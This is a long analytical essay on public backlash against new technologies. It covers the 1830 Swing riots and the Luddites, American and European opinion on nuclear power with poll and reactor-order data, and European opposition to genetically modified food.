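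Historians had long blamed the unrest of 1830–1832 on threshing machines, poverty, the poor laws and the loss of common land, but they had not measured how much each contributed. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms on sale with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in government farm surveys and compared the result with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes where they found a machine and 13.6% of those where they found none.

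This gap could overstate or understate the machines' effect on rioting. Machines may have spread in places that were likely to riot for other reasons, or farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying them. Caprettini and Voth therefore needed a factor that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting, and they chose heavy clay soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines. The soil predated the farmers, so their fear of riots could not have affected it. Clay parishes also resembled the others in population density, occupations and poor relief, and had seen no less unrest before 1830.

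After adjusting for other characteristics, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 / 0.034). A simple comparison of parishes that doesn't use soil gives less than 0.4 riots per machine.

The higher figure cannot be right for every recorded machine, because the roughly 600 recorded machines would then account for about 3,800 riots, and the data contain only about 3,000. The most likely explanation is that most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If newspapers missed machines at that rate everywhere, each machine, recorded or not, caused about 0.7 riots, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3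 riots per parish.

The evidence that machines caused riots is good, although the exact number of riots per machine is uncertain. Wheat parishes might have been more prone to riot even without machines, perhaps because they hired many labourers for the harvest and had little work for them in winter. But Voth and Caprettini (2017), in *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of the study, calculated that such a direct effect of soil would have to account for about three-quarters of the total before their result lost statistical significance. The effect would also have to have appeared only in 1830.

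Machines led to less unrest where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons are more tentative because they do not use the soil method.

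### What happened to the threshing machines

The writer Naomi Clifford counts 252 people condemned to death over the riots, 19 of whom were hanged. Griffin (2009) reports in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?* that special courts in five counties also transported 359 people to Australia. Yet the labourers may have held the machines back. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that theirs was the most effective machine breaking of all, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale.

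Voth and Caprettini tested this by counting advertisements for threshing and mowing machines in eight years between 1832 and 1853. A parish at an average distance from the nearest machine-breaking adopted 42% more machines than a parish where rioters had broken one. The published article does not include this result. Farmers who feared arson had reason not to advertise that they owned a machine, so the real gap may have been smaller. Farmers eventually mechanised threshing, but Hobsbawm and the advertisements both suggest that the riots delayed it by years in the places they hit, even though no law banned the machines.

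The Luddites achieved less than the rioters who broke machines on farms, which were scattered and much harder to guard than a few large mills. Yorkshire's small workshops did not put their shearing frames back, but the fortified mills kept using theirs. One Lancashire firm announced that it would stop running its power looms, but the weavers won no general limit on them.

### Did the protesters misjudge progress?

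Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* notes that many people in England's governing circles saw Luddism as blind and futile resistance to progress. Later history gives this view some support. The average British wage rose by 123% in real terms between 1840 and 1900, and mechanised industry made the croppers' grandchildren far richer than the croppers had been.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey disagrees. *The Technology Trap* (Frey, 2019) accepts the long-run gains but argues that the immediate consequences were devastating for much of the population. An earlier paper, *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018), says that a sizeable share of the workforce was worse off "by almost any measure". On this view, the machine breakers understood their own interests and lost because they had less power. Frey offers this history as a warning about AI, which many people expect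 to take their jobs.

According to Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12%. From 1800 to 1830 the real wage did not grow at all. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described factory owners growing rich while workers stayed poor. Allen argues that new machinery raised the demand for capital, so the gains went to profits. Owners reinvested the profits, and once there was enough capital, wages began to rise with output.

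In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) thinks that this exaggerates the gap. Using newer estimates of national output, both output per worker and real wages rose slowly between 1770 and 1820, by about 16% and 12% respectively. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result. Other historians have put the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 as high as 35% and 46.5%, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their estimates.

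Crafts also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. That share is (w/p) / (Y/L), where w is the money wage, p the price level, Y real output and L the number of workers. Allen measured p by the cost of living, but it should be the price of what workers produce. The two diverged because British factories were making goods such as cotton cloth much more cheaply, while the prices of things workers bought did not fall as much. Using output prices, workers' share rises slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Wages could therefore buy little more than before even while workers' share of national income held steady.

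National averages don't show whether the machine breakers were mistaken, because most workers were not croppers or handloom weavers. Weavers gained at first, when mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, but their pay and conditions worsened once factories began to weave by machine, according to the Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026). Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, find that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. The economist David Ricardo had expected machinery to help workers but changed his mind, probably because of what was happening in textiles. Average wages began to catch up by 1840, when a weaver who was 20 in 1812 would have been 48.

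Frey is therefore right about the workers whom machines replaced, even if Crafts is right about the average. But the hardship of 1811 and 1812 also came from war, which had closed foreign markets, including the American one, and from two bad harvests, which had raised food prices.

Frey's claim about power also holds up. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* recounts, in a review of his book, that for centuries European rulers had often sided with workers against new machines because they feared unrest. In Britain, a commercial class that profited from machinery had influence in Parliament. In 1809 Parliament repealed the old laws regulating the woollen industry, which croppers had tried to use against an earlier machine, and in 1812 it sent the army against the machine breakers.

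### Acceptance or repression?

Open attacks on machines had largely stopped by the end of April 1812, after little more than a year. That was far too soon for people to have got used to machines that were taking their work, and there is little sign that they had. After the attack on Rawfolds Mill failed, people chalked calls for vengeance on doors and walls, and nobody would tell the authorities who had taken part. Force clearly stopped the attacks on the big mills, but without opinion polls it is impossible to know how many people later accepted the machines.

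Force, better economic conditions, and concessions from some employers all contributed to the decline of machine breaking. EBSCO attributes the lull by December 1812 to both suppression and an improving economy, and farms began hiring again in the spring of 1831. During the Swing riots, many farmers agreed to a minimum wage, and others gave up their machines.

Griffin doubts that the trials crushed Swing. In four south-eastern counties, he found nearly eleven times as many arson attacks between Christmas 1830 and the end of 1831 as earlier historians had counted. Crowds now seldom broke machines in public, but people burned haystacks at night, which was harder to punish. He found only one threshing machine broken in those counties in 1832 and 1833. Labourers had fewer machines left to break by then, so the drop in machine breaking is poor evidence that hostility had passed. Some were still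 angry at farmers who had given up their machines. In February 1831, arsonists set fire to the property of a Fareham farmer named Godwin, who had stopped using his threshing machine long before.

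## Nuclear power

Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear power since 1945, so the dates of the hostility can be compared with the dates of the events that people blame for it. Opinion had begun to turn against nuclear power before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975. The accident is still usually blamed for both the backlash and the end of new reactors. Gallup (2019), for example, wrote that it "effectively halted the expansion of nuclear power".

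### Opinion before the accident

In 1957, 20% of Americans thought nuclear power was almost sure to bring great benefits, and another 56% thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely. These figures come from HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a history based on the Roper Center's poll archive. Opinion was a little less favorable by 1964, when 45% expected nuclear power to be a benefit to mankind and 28% a curse. In 1976, 48% still wanted more nuclear plants and 31% did not.

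IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* dates the first opposition to nuclear power to the 1960s, when environmentalists worried that warm water from nuclear plants would harm streams. Fallout from weapons tests later led people to ask about radioactive waste from reactors.

National polls on building more plants were slow to show this, but a question about a plant in the respondent's own community showed it earlier. In October 1978, five months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Harris poll found 56% against a nuclear plant in their community and 35% in favour. This was the first strong majority against a local plant, and a sharp reversal of Harris's results from previous years. That same month, Harris still found that supporters of nuclear power in general outnumbered opponents two to one. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) compiled twelve surveys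 on local plants from 1969 to 1986 and also found majority opposition before the accident.

At least one insider anticipated public opposition to nuclear power. Alvin Weinberg, a leading figure in American reactor development, wrote in 1976 that public acceptance was a question "we missed rather badly in the very early days". At the time, supporters still outnumbered opponents by about three to one in the Harris poll.

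A backlash against nuclear power can happen without a disaster. Kolb notes in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* that Austria finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf in 1978, and that voters in a referendum that year stopped it from starting up.

### What the accidents changed

American support for nuclear power fell after the Three Mile Island accident, but much of the effect wore off within months. A review in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, covered more than 40 polls from April 1979 to January 1980. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident, 1 point shortly afterwards and 19 points by August. Opponents took the lead twice in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident, but by January supporters were ahead by 12 points. Over the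 whole period, opposition grew by about 7 points.

On the local question there was almost no change. CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated it soon after the accident and got nearly the same answers as Harris had in October. The share calling nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, to 30%. (The Harris trend figures reached the reviewers through the Edison Electric Institute, the electric utilities' trade association, but a separate series by the polling firm Cambridge Reports showed a similar pattern.)

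The reviewers offered two explanations for this mild reaction. One was that people could see the accident either as reassuring, because the emergency systems had worked and nobody had been hurt, or as a lucky escape. The other was that much of the shift in opinion had already happened.

Many Americans in 1979 seem to have preferred safer reactors to no reactors. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions were answered. But only 21% to 26% would have objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards, and no more than a fifth wanted every plant closed permanently. Opposition could shift by 40 points depending on how much safety was promised in the wording of the poll question.

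A lasting majority against building more plants came later, but two accounts of Rosa's research differ on when. His 2001 article says that the public was ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, "crystallized opposition". IEEE Spectrum, reporting on his analysis of 26 years of polls, says that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, that much of the change tracked the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. According to HuffPost, the first majority was the 62% who opposed more plants after Chernobyl.

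These accounts can be partly reconciled if opposition was already close to a majority when Chernobyl happened. The weapons explanation is plausible, since reactors score so high on dread risk that talk of nuclear war could easily make people more afraid of them, but a correlation in time cannot establish it. Gallup found that willingness to accept a plant within five miles fell from 42% in 1976 to 23% in 1986, but that period includes both accidents, the arms build-up and the loss of support before 1979, so the drop doesn't show which explanation is right.

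Even after Chernobyl, many opponents of new nuclear plants accepted the existing ones. In an April 1986 poll for *USA Today*, 47% of these opponents said the existing plants should keep running, and 45% wanted them shut. That November, a poll for USCEA, an industry group, found that 52% of Americans considered nuclear power a "not good, but realistic choice".

Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact* lists several other accidents, from the 1950s and 1960s, that drew little attention at the time, including leaks at Windscale in England and the partial meltdown of an experimental American reactor. A second article in Resources reports that after Three Mile Island, opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, barely changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, where 76% nonetheless called the accident serious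 or catastrophic.

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 38% of Americans said the accident made them less likely to support new plants and 57% said it had no effect. In a Gallup poll two weeks after the accident, a majority still considered nuclear plants safe. By September, Americans who favoured using nuclear power outnumbered opponents nearly two to one.

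Support in Gallup's polls fell most sharply five years later, when there had been no new accident. Opposition to nuclear energy rose from 43% in 2015 to 54% in 2016 (Common Dreams, 2016), and Republican support fell from 68% to 53%. Gallup attributed this to cheaper oil and gas, which made people see less need for reactors.

### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

If public hostility stopped the building of reactors, orders should have fallen after the public turned against nuclear power. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists orders by year.

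| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

Reactor orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, when most polls still showed the public in favour of nuclear power. Utilities eventually cancelled 124 reactors, 53 of them before 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened that year, so it cannot explain the fall in orders or the early cancellations, and national opinion can explain little of either.

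Electricity demand explains much more. American electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, and utilities ordered plants expecting that to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, use grew far more slowly. The Energy Information Administration's figures imply that total generation rose by only about a quarter between 1973 and 1983. A utility that had ordered enough reactors to double its output needed few of them.

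Reactors were also the easiest thing for utilities to put off, because they cost a great deal before producing any power to sell. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors they had already ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Government studies from the period put demand and money near the top of their lists of causes, but most also included public attitudes. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's auditor, GAO, gives five main reasons: slower growth in demand, difficulty raising money, slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power, and construction problems such as a shortage of skilled workers. The study covered all kinds of power plants, so some of these reasons also applied to coal plants. The Energy Information Administration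 blamed demand, finance and regulation in *Nuclear plant cancellations* (1983).

In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in a report that nuclear power was an option "no electric utility would seriously consider". The report's cover showed a reactor in Washington State that its owners had deferred indefinitely after spending $2.1 billion and finishing 60% of it.

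Delay and interest multiply each other's effect on the cost of a plant, so nobody can neatly divide the blame between protesters and bankers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant costs $1 billion to build and that the utility borrows the money, on average, halfway through construction. At 7% interest, the total is $1.23 billion if construction takes six years and $1.50 billion if it takes twelve. At 12% interest, the totals are $1.40 billion and $1.97 billion. The same six-year delay is about twice as expensive at the higher rate. A lawsuit that a utility could have easily withstood in 1968 might therefore have been ruinous in 1981, when interest rates were very high.

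Opponents caused some of the delay by challenging licences at hearings and in court. Stricter safety rules raised costs, but they are harder to attribute to public hostility, because officials may have written them partly in response to public fear and partly because engineers kept finding faults. Utilities also caused delays by suspending construction when they ran short of money or customers. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt found that by 1986 no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's construction or operating licence.

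Opponents sometimes stopped a reactor outright. The Shoreham plant on Long Island got its full-power licence in April 1989, closed two months later and never restarted. Local officials had refused for years to take part in plans for evacuating the area.

Shoreham was unusual, though. Regulators issued no operating licences in 1979, the year of the accident, but they issued 49 full-power licences between 1980 and 1990. While opposition was becoming a majority view, the number of operable reactors rose from 69 to 112, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% to 19%. The backlash therefore did not show up in how much the technology was used.

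Britain missed its nuclear target by more than half without much of a backlash. Koopmans and Duyvendak report that the British government planned in 1974 to get 43% of the country's electricity from nuclear power, and that by 1988 the share had reached only 19%. The British anti-nuclear movement was very weak, and many of the delays came from problems inside the industry.

Public hostility probably did more to prevent a revival than to start the collapse. In 1989, GAO named increased costs and strong public opposition as reasons not to order a reactor. A utility would have had to commit to a project of up to 15 years in a country where most people did not want more plants. The industry had neither cheaper reactors, which might have overcome the opposition, nor a friendlier public, which might have made reactors somewhat cheaper.

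### France and West Germany

France and West Germany built the same kind of technology, faced the same oil shock and began with large plans for nuclear power. The figures below come from Koopmans and Duyvendak. Net opposition is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear power worthwhile.

| | France | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
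| Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | 68% | 47% |
| Nuclear share reached in 1988 | 70% | 34% |
| Net opposition, 1978 | +2 | +11 |
| Net opposition, 1987 | −3 | +19 |
| Protest participants per million inhabitants, 1975–89 | 9,000 | 26,000 |

In the early 1970s, the French anti-nuclear movement was an example to the Germans. It mobilised at least as many people as any other in Europe at the time, and in 1975 French protesters crossed the border to help occupy the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in a campaign that eventually succeeded. By the end of the 1980s, German activists were leading the few protests that still took place at the French plants near the border. Greater anxiety among Germans therefore does not seem enough to explain why the two movements diverged.

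Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, looked to political institutions to explain protest against nuclear power. He compared France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States on how open each system was to new demands, through parties, legislatures and consultation, and on how well each government could carry out its chosen policies. Sweden and the United States were both open, but Sweden had a strong capacity to carry out policy and the United States a weak one. France and West Germany were both fairly closed, so protesters there turned to confrontation, such as occupying sites.

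The French state was centralised and controlled its electricity company, so it could keep building despite protests at the sites. In West Germany, authority was divided between the federal government and the states, and courts could hold up licences, so opponents had many more opportunities to obstruct a project. Even when France's new Socialist government allowed local referendums on nuclear projects in the early 1980s, regional bodies could overrule the results, and the government and the electricity company threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship.

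Kitschelt also questioned a rival explanation, that France protected its nuclear programme because it lacked strong oil companies to supply its energy. He pointed out that West Germany and Sweden had fairly weak energy industries too, yet both retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power.

Protest surged in West Germany after Chernobyl but hardly grew in France, which supports his emphasis on institutions. French authorities claimed that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and no major party contradicted them. The West German government was also reassuring, but it could not make state and local governments agree, and several of them closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables. At one bridge over the Rhine, people on the German side left their lettuces uneaten, while officials on the French side declared very similar ones harmless.

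Institutions were only part of the reason. Less than a month before Chernobyl, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, so the German movement had organisation and a target, which the Dutch movement lacked. The Dutch government postponed its decision on new reactors shortly before an election, with almost no protest at the time, perhaps because politicians could guess how the public would react if they went ahead. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

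Kitschelt's two qualities also change too slowly to explain why the French movement collapsed. The Socialists had supported the movement in opposition, but after winning power in 1981 they kept the nuclear programme almost unaltered, and many activists gave up. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, Rucht (1990) compared protest in the United States, France and West Germany and judged the existing theory of political opportunities too simple to explain the variety of movements and tactics.

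Kolb criticises the choice of cases in earlier work. Nearly all the comparative studies used some or all of Kitschelt's four countries, which had unusually large conflicts, so they had the same weakness as the studies of economic growth that Geddes criticised. Kolb compared 18 rich democracies and found that institutions affected the outcome, but so did public opinion, conflict among political elites and how much the movement demanded. He expected preventing a first reactor to be easier than closing existing ones. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* likewise argues that neither a critical public nor sizeable protest is enough to change policy.

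### Does opinion follow policy?

Koopmans and Duyvendak argued that public hostility to nuclear power was a result of opponents' success rather than its cause. In their view, people came to see nuclear power as a problem where opponents had managed to stop it, and accepted it where there was no hope of stopping it. In their figures for eight European countries, the fraction of the 1974 nuclear plan that a country had completed by 1988 has a correlation of −0.81 with net opposition in 1987, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation with net opposition in 1978 is +0.28. Early hostility did not predict which countries would build less, but by 1987 the public tended to be more hostile in countries that had built less of what they had planned.

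The sample has only eight countries, and referendum results had to replace polls for Switzerland. Italy, one of the most dramatic cases, also does not fit the argument neatly. Net opposition there rose from −24 in 1978 to +46 in 1987, but the government abandoned nuclear power after a national referendum in 1987, so voters seem to have turned against it before the final decision. The argument is more convincing for Denmark, where the authorities planned reactors but never built one, and net opposition rose from −3 to +49.

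If this account is even partly right, the French public accepted nuclear power more out of resignation than because it felt reassured. That would weaken the claim that backlashes pass with familiarity, because opposition can also fall when a government refuses to give way. The French case also suggests that polls are a poor guide to what will happen next, since the public was slightly against the programme in 1978 and the state still completed it in full.

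The two countries kept diverging after the period these studies cover. Around 2000, Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with power companies to retire the country's reactors as they aged. After the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government shut eight of them at once, and the last three closed in April 2023. The accident had a much larger effect on German policy than on American opinion.

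### The American recovery

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports polling since 1994 on whether Americans favour using nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Support was 57% in 1994, only eight years after Chernobyl, but opinion was evenly divided by 2001. Support peaked at 62% in 2010, fell to 44% in 2016 and stood at 49% in 2019. It then recovered to 55% in 2023 and 61% in 2025, when 35% were opposed.

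These figures are about using nuclear power, which has always been more popular than building new plants. Rosa reports that in March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. Whether the backlash had passed by the late 1990s therefore depends on whether it is measured by attitudes to using nuclear power or to building plants. Support for building had also grown by 2025, when Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* found that about six in ten Americans favoured more plants, up from 43% five years earlier.

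In March 2026 Gallup asked a different question, about how much emphasis the country should put on various sources of energy. Gallup (2026) found that 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019, while 25% wanted less. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), from the same month, shows that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, both up from 2022.

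Support for having a nuclear plant nearby has grown more slowly. In 2026, 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area, including 34% who were strongly opposed, and 45% were in favour. In 2001, 63% were opposed and 34% were in favour. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) also reports that 67% of women and 38% of men were opposed in 2026. About seven in ten Americans in the same survey opposed an AI data centre in their area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*.

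Industry polls tend to show more support for nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, sponsors its own polls, and IEEE Spectrum notes that most industry polls ask about the future, which draws more favourable answers. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) has the highest recent figure, with 77% in favour of nuclear energy. Bisconti Research used an online panel, and its report includes advice on winning over undecided people. Its question is nearly the same as Gallup's, but in 2025 Bisconti found 28% opposed, while Gallup found 35%.

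Bisconti's results also show that people hold these opinions loosely. In 2025 the company showed respondents one graph of how steadily different kinds of power plant run. The share strongly in favour of nuclear energy rose from 29% to 44% and opposition fell from 28% to 15%, but nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

Familiarity does not explain the recovery very well. Americans had lived with commercial reactors for about sixty years when support hit its low in 2016, and most of the plants running then were still running in 2025. People in Bisconti's survey felt less informed about nuclear energy in 2026 than a year earlier, but viewed it more favourably. Generational change is not a simple explanation either. Adults under 35 were the most willing to accept a local plant in Gallup's 2026 poll, but were slightly less likely than older people to want more emphasis on nuclear power.

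The need for electricity seems to explain changes in support for nuclear power better. Gallup links the peak in support in 2010 to expensive oil, the low in 2016 to cheap fuel, and part of the latest rise to inflation. In Bisconti's survey, 44% of people who considered energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. By 2025 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had promised to support a large expansion of nuclear power because their AI data centres needed the electricity. If support depends on scarcity, it could fall again the next time energy is cheap, even without an accident.

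## Genetically modified food

European opposition to GM food grew without any accident like the one at Three Mile Island. A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually by inserting genes from another species. The first widely planted GM crops could survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. By about 2000 more than half of American soybeans, a quarter of the corn and over 70% of the cotton came from GM seed, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. By then the main British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union had stopped approving new GM crops. In 2018 American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of GM crops and European farmers about 0.1 million.

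### How Europe turned against it

Scientists first spliced genes into bacteria in 1973 and into plants in the early 1980s. In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what genetic modification was. A few groups, such as the German Greens, questioned its safety, but Europe had almost no rules on it until 1990.

In Slovic's 1985 hazard surveys, Americans rated DNA technology about as high as nuclear power on unknown risk and moderately high on dread. These ratings were an early sign that people might come to fear the technology, but they didn't show where or when. The United States itself went on to accept GM food.

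Europeans began to pay attention to genetically modified food in 1996. That March the British government admitted that BSE ("mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people who ate infected beef. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. A few weeks later the EU approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to tolerate its weedkiller. The first shipments arrived in the autumn, mixed with ordinary soybeans. Soy is an ingredient in many processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid the modified beans.

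Then, in February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Like BSE, the cloning had nothing to do with GM food. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes how press coverage moved within three days from animal cloning to eugenics and designer babies.

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food blocked ships and destroyed trial crops. In 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved. In March 1998 Iceland, a small British supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its products. According to *GM Foods* (Birks, 2000), alarming headlines in Britain peaked during ten days in February 1999. A group of scientists had just defended Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had said on television that GM potatoes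 harmed rats. By that spring the major supermarkets had followed Iceland.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of GM products until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing them. The EU approved no new GM crop from late 1998 until May 2004, although no law imposed a moratorium.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that six countries had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The EU had started approving GM crops again by then, mostly for import, and the ruling did little to change what European farmers grew. In 2015 the EU gave member states the right to ban growing GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as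 land use or farm policy. Seventeen of the 28 members used this right for their whole territory, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia.

### The Eurobarometer surveys

The best evidence on public opinion comes from the Eurobarometer, a regular survey conducted for the European Commission with a random sample of about 1,000 people in each EU country. George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, helped design its questions on biotechnology. In 1996 and 1999 interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged.

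The four yes-or-no answers can combine in sixteen ways, but only three combinations were common. Supporters found GM food useful, safe and morally acceptable, and wanted to encourage it. Risk-tolerant supporters gave the same answers, except that they considered it risky. Opponents found it useless, risky and immoral, and did not want to encourage it. Gaskell called people with one of these three combinations the "decided public". Opponents rose from 39% of this group in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

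Opponents were a majority of the decided public in 1999, but more than half of the people interviewed were not in that group. As a share of everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while both kinds of supporter together fell from 32% to 21%. More people gave mixed answers or none. Even so, the average answer on whether to encourage GM food was negative.

European opposition to genetically modified food did not extend to all biotechnology. In 1999, only 13% of the decided public opposed using modified bacteria to make medicines, and 8% opposed genetic testing.

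The countries most hostile to GM food were also not the same as those most hostile to nuclear power. Among people who had decided on GM food, 65% opposed it in France and 51% in Germany. Yet the French state had built its reactors with little lasting resistance, while German protesters had fought theirs for years. A general German anxiety about technology, or a general French calm, can't explain both cases.

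### Was the problem risk or lack of benefit?

Many scientists and companies thought people opposed GM food because they overestimated the risk. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) proposed in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that the lack of a benefit mattered more. They had noticed that people in group discussions in ten countries asked why anyone needed to modify food when the shops were already full of food.

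The test of this idea used two statements from the 1999 survey: that GM food "will bring benefits to many people" and that it poses no risk to future generations. Excluding neutral and "don't know" answers left 4,524 respondents in four groups.

| | Sees a risk | Sees no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a benefit | 18% of respondents, of whom 52% would encourage GM food | 14%, of whom 81% would |
| Sees no benefit | 62%, of whom 17% would | 6%, of whom 27% would |

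The largest group saw a risk and no benefit, and support among them was 17%. Support was 27% among people who saw neither a risk nor a benefit, and 52% among people who saw both. If these perceptions caused the differences in support, convincing sceptics that GM food was safe would have won over far fewer of them than convincing them that it had benefits.

Gaskell and colleagues inferred that many people stop thinking about a product once they see no use for it, so its risks hardly matter to them. They compared GM food with mobile phones, which people kept buying despite reports that phones might damage the brain. Their statistical model provides some evidence for this inference. Predicted support differed between people who saw the least risk and those who saw the most by about 0.7 points on a four-point scale if they strongly believed in the benefits, but by only about 0.3 if they saw none.

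The evidence for that mental shortcut is thin, though. Letting the effect of risk vary with perceived benefit raised the share of variation the model explained only from 27.0% to 27.3%. The researchers also acknowledged that they reached this interpretation after seeing the data. Dislike may also come first. Someone who finds GM food disgusting may deny that it has any benefits, just as Slovic found that people judge unattractive things to be riskier. Many opponents did say they were afraid, with 84% of them agreeing in the same survey with the statement "I dread the idea of GM food".

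A later survey also counts against the idea that benefits would have been enough. In 2002 the Eurobarometer asked people whether they would buy GM food if it were cheaper, tasted better or contained less pesticide residue. Most would still have rejected it, according to *European Consumers Not Tempted to GM Food*, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop. But hardly any GM food was on sale, so the survey report interprets the answers as those of citizens rather than shoppers. Some British shoppers did buy GM food when they had the choice. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée that cost less per gram than the ordinary kind, and it sold well until they stopped stocking it in 1999.

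### Why Europe and not the United States?

When pollsters put the Eurobarometer question to Americans, 69% said that GM food was useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. Gaskell and colleagues think this may be one of the main reasons for the difference in opinion between the two continents. But it doesn't explain why Americans saw GM food as more useful, since the same soybean offered an American shopper no more than a French one. Americans may have been more optimistic about technology in general, or may have heard less criticism of GM food.

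Many scientists blamed opposition to GM food on ignorance. In the 1999 survey, people who did better on a ten-question biology quiz were more likely to see benefits in GM food, but no less likely to see risks. *Attitudes to biotechnology* reports only weak evidence for the idea that "to know science is to love it". A European study involving the sociologist Brian Wynne concluded that education campaigns would not win acceptance, according to Times Higher Education's *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology*. Wynne thought institutions had caused the conflict by the way they handled the issue, including their denial of uncertainty.

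Trust in institutions has more support as an explanation. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* summarises work by the policy scholar Moore, who traced much of Europe's resistance to a loss of confidence in science after events with no direct link to genetic engineering. In the 1999 survey, people who thought government, industry and shops were doing a good job on biotechnology saw it as less risky and more beneficial. An earlier comparison by Gaskell's group also found that Americans trusted their regulators more than Europeans trusted theirs.

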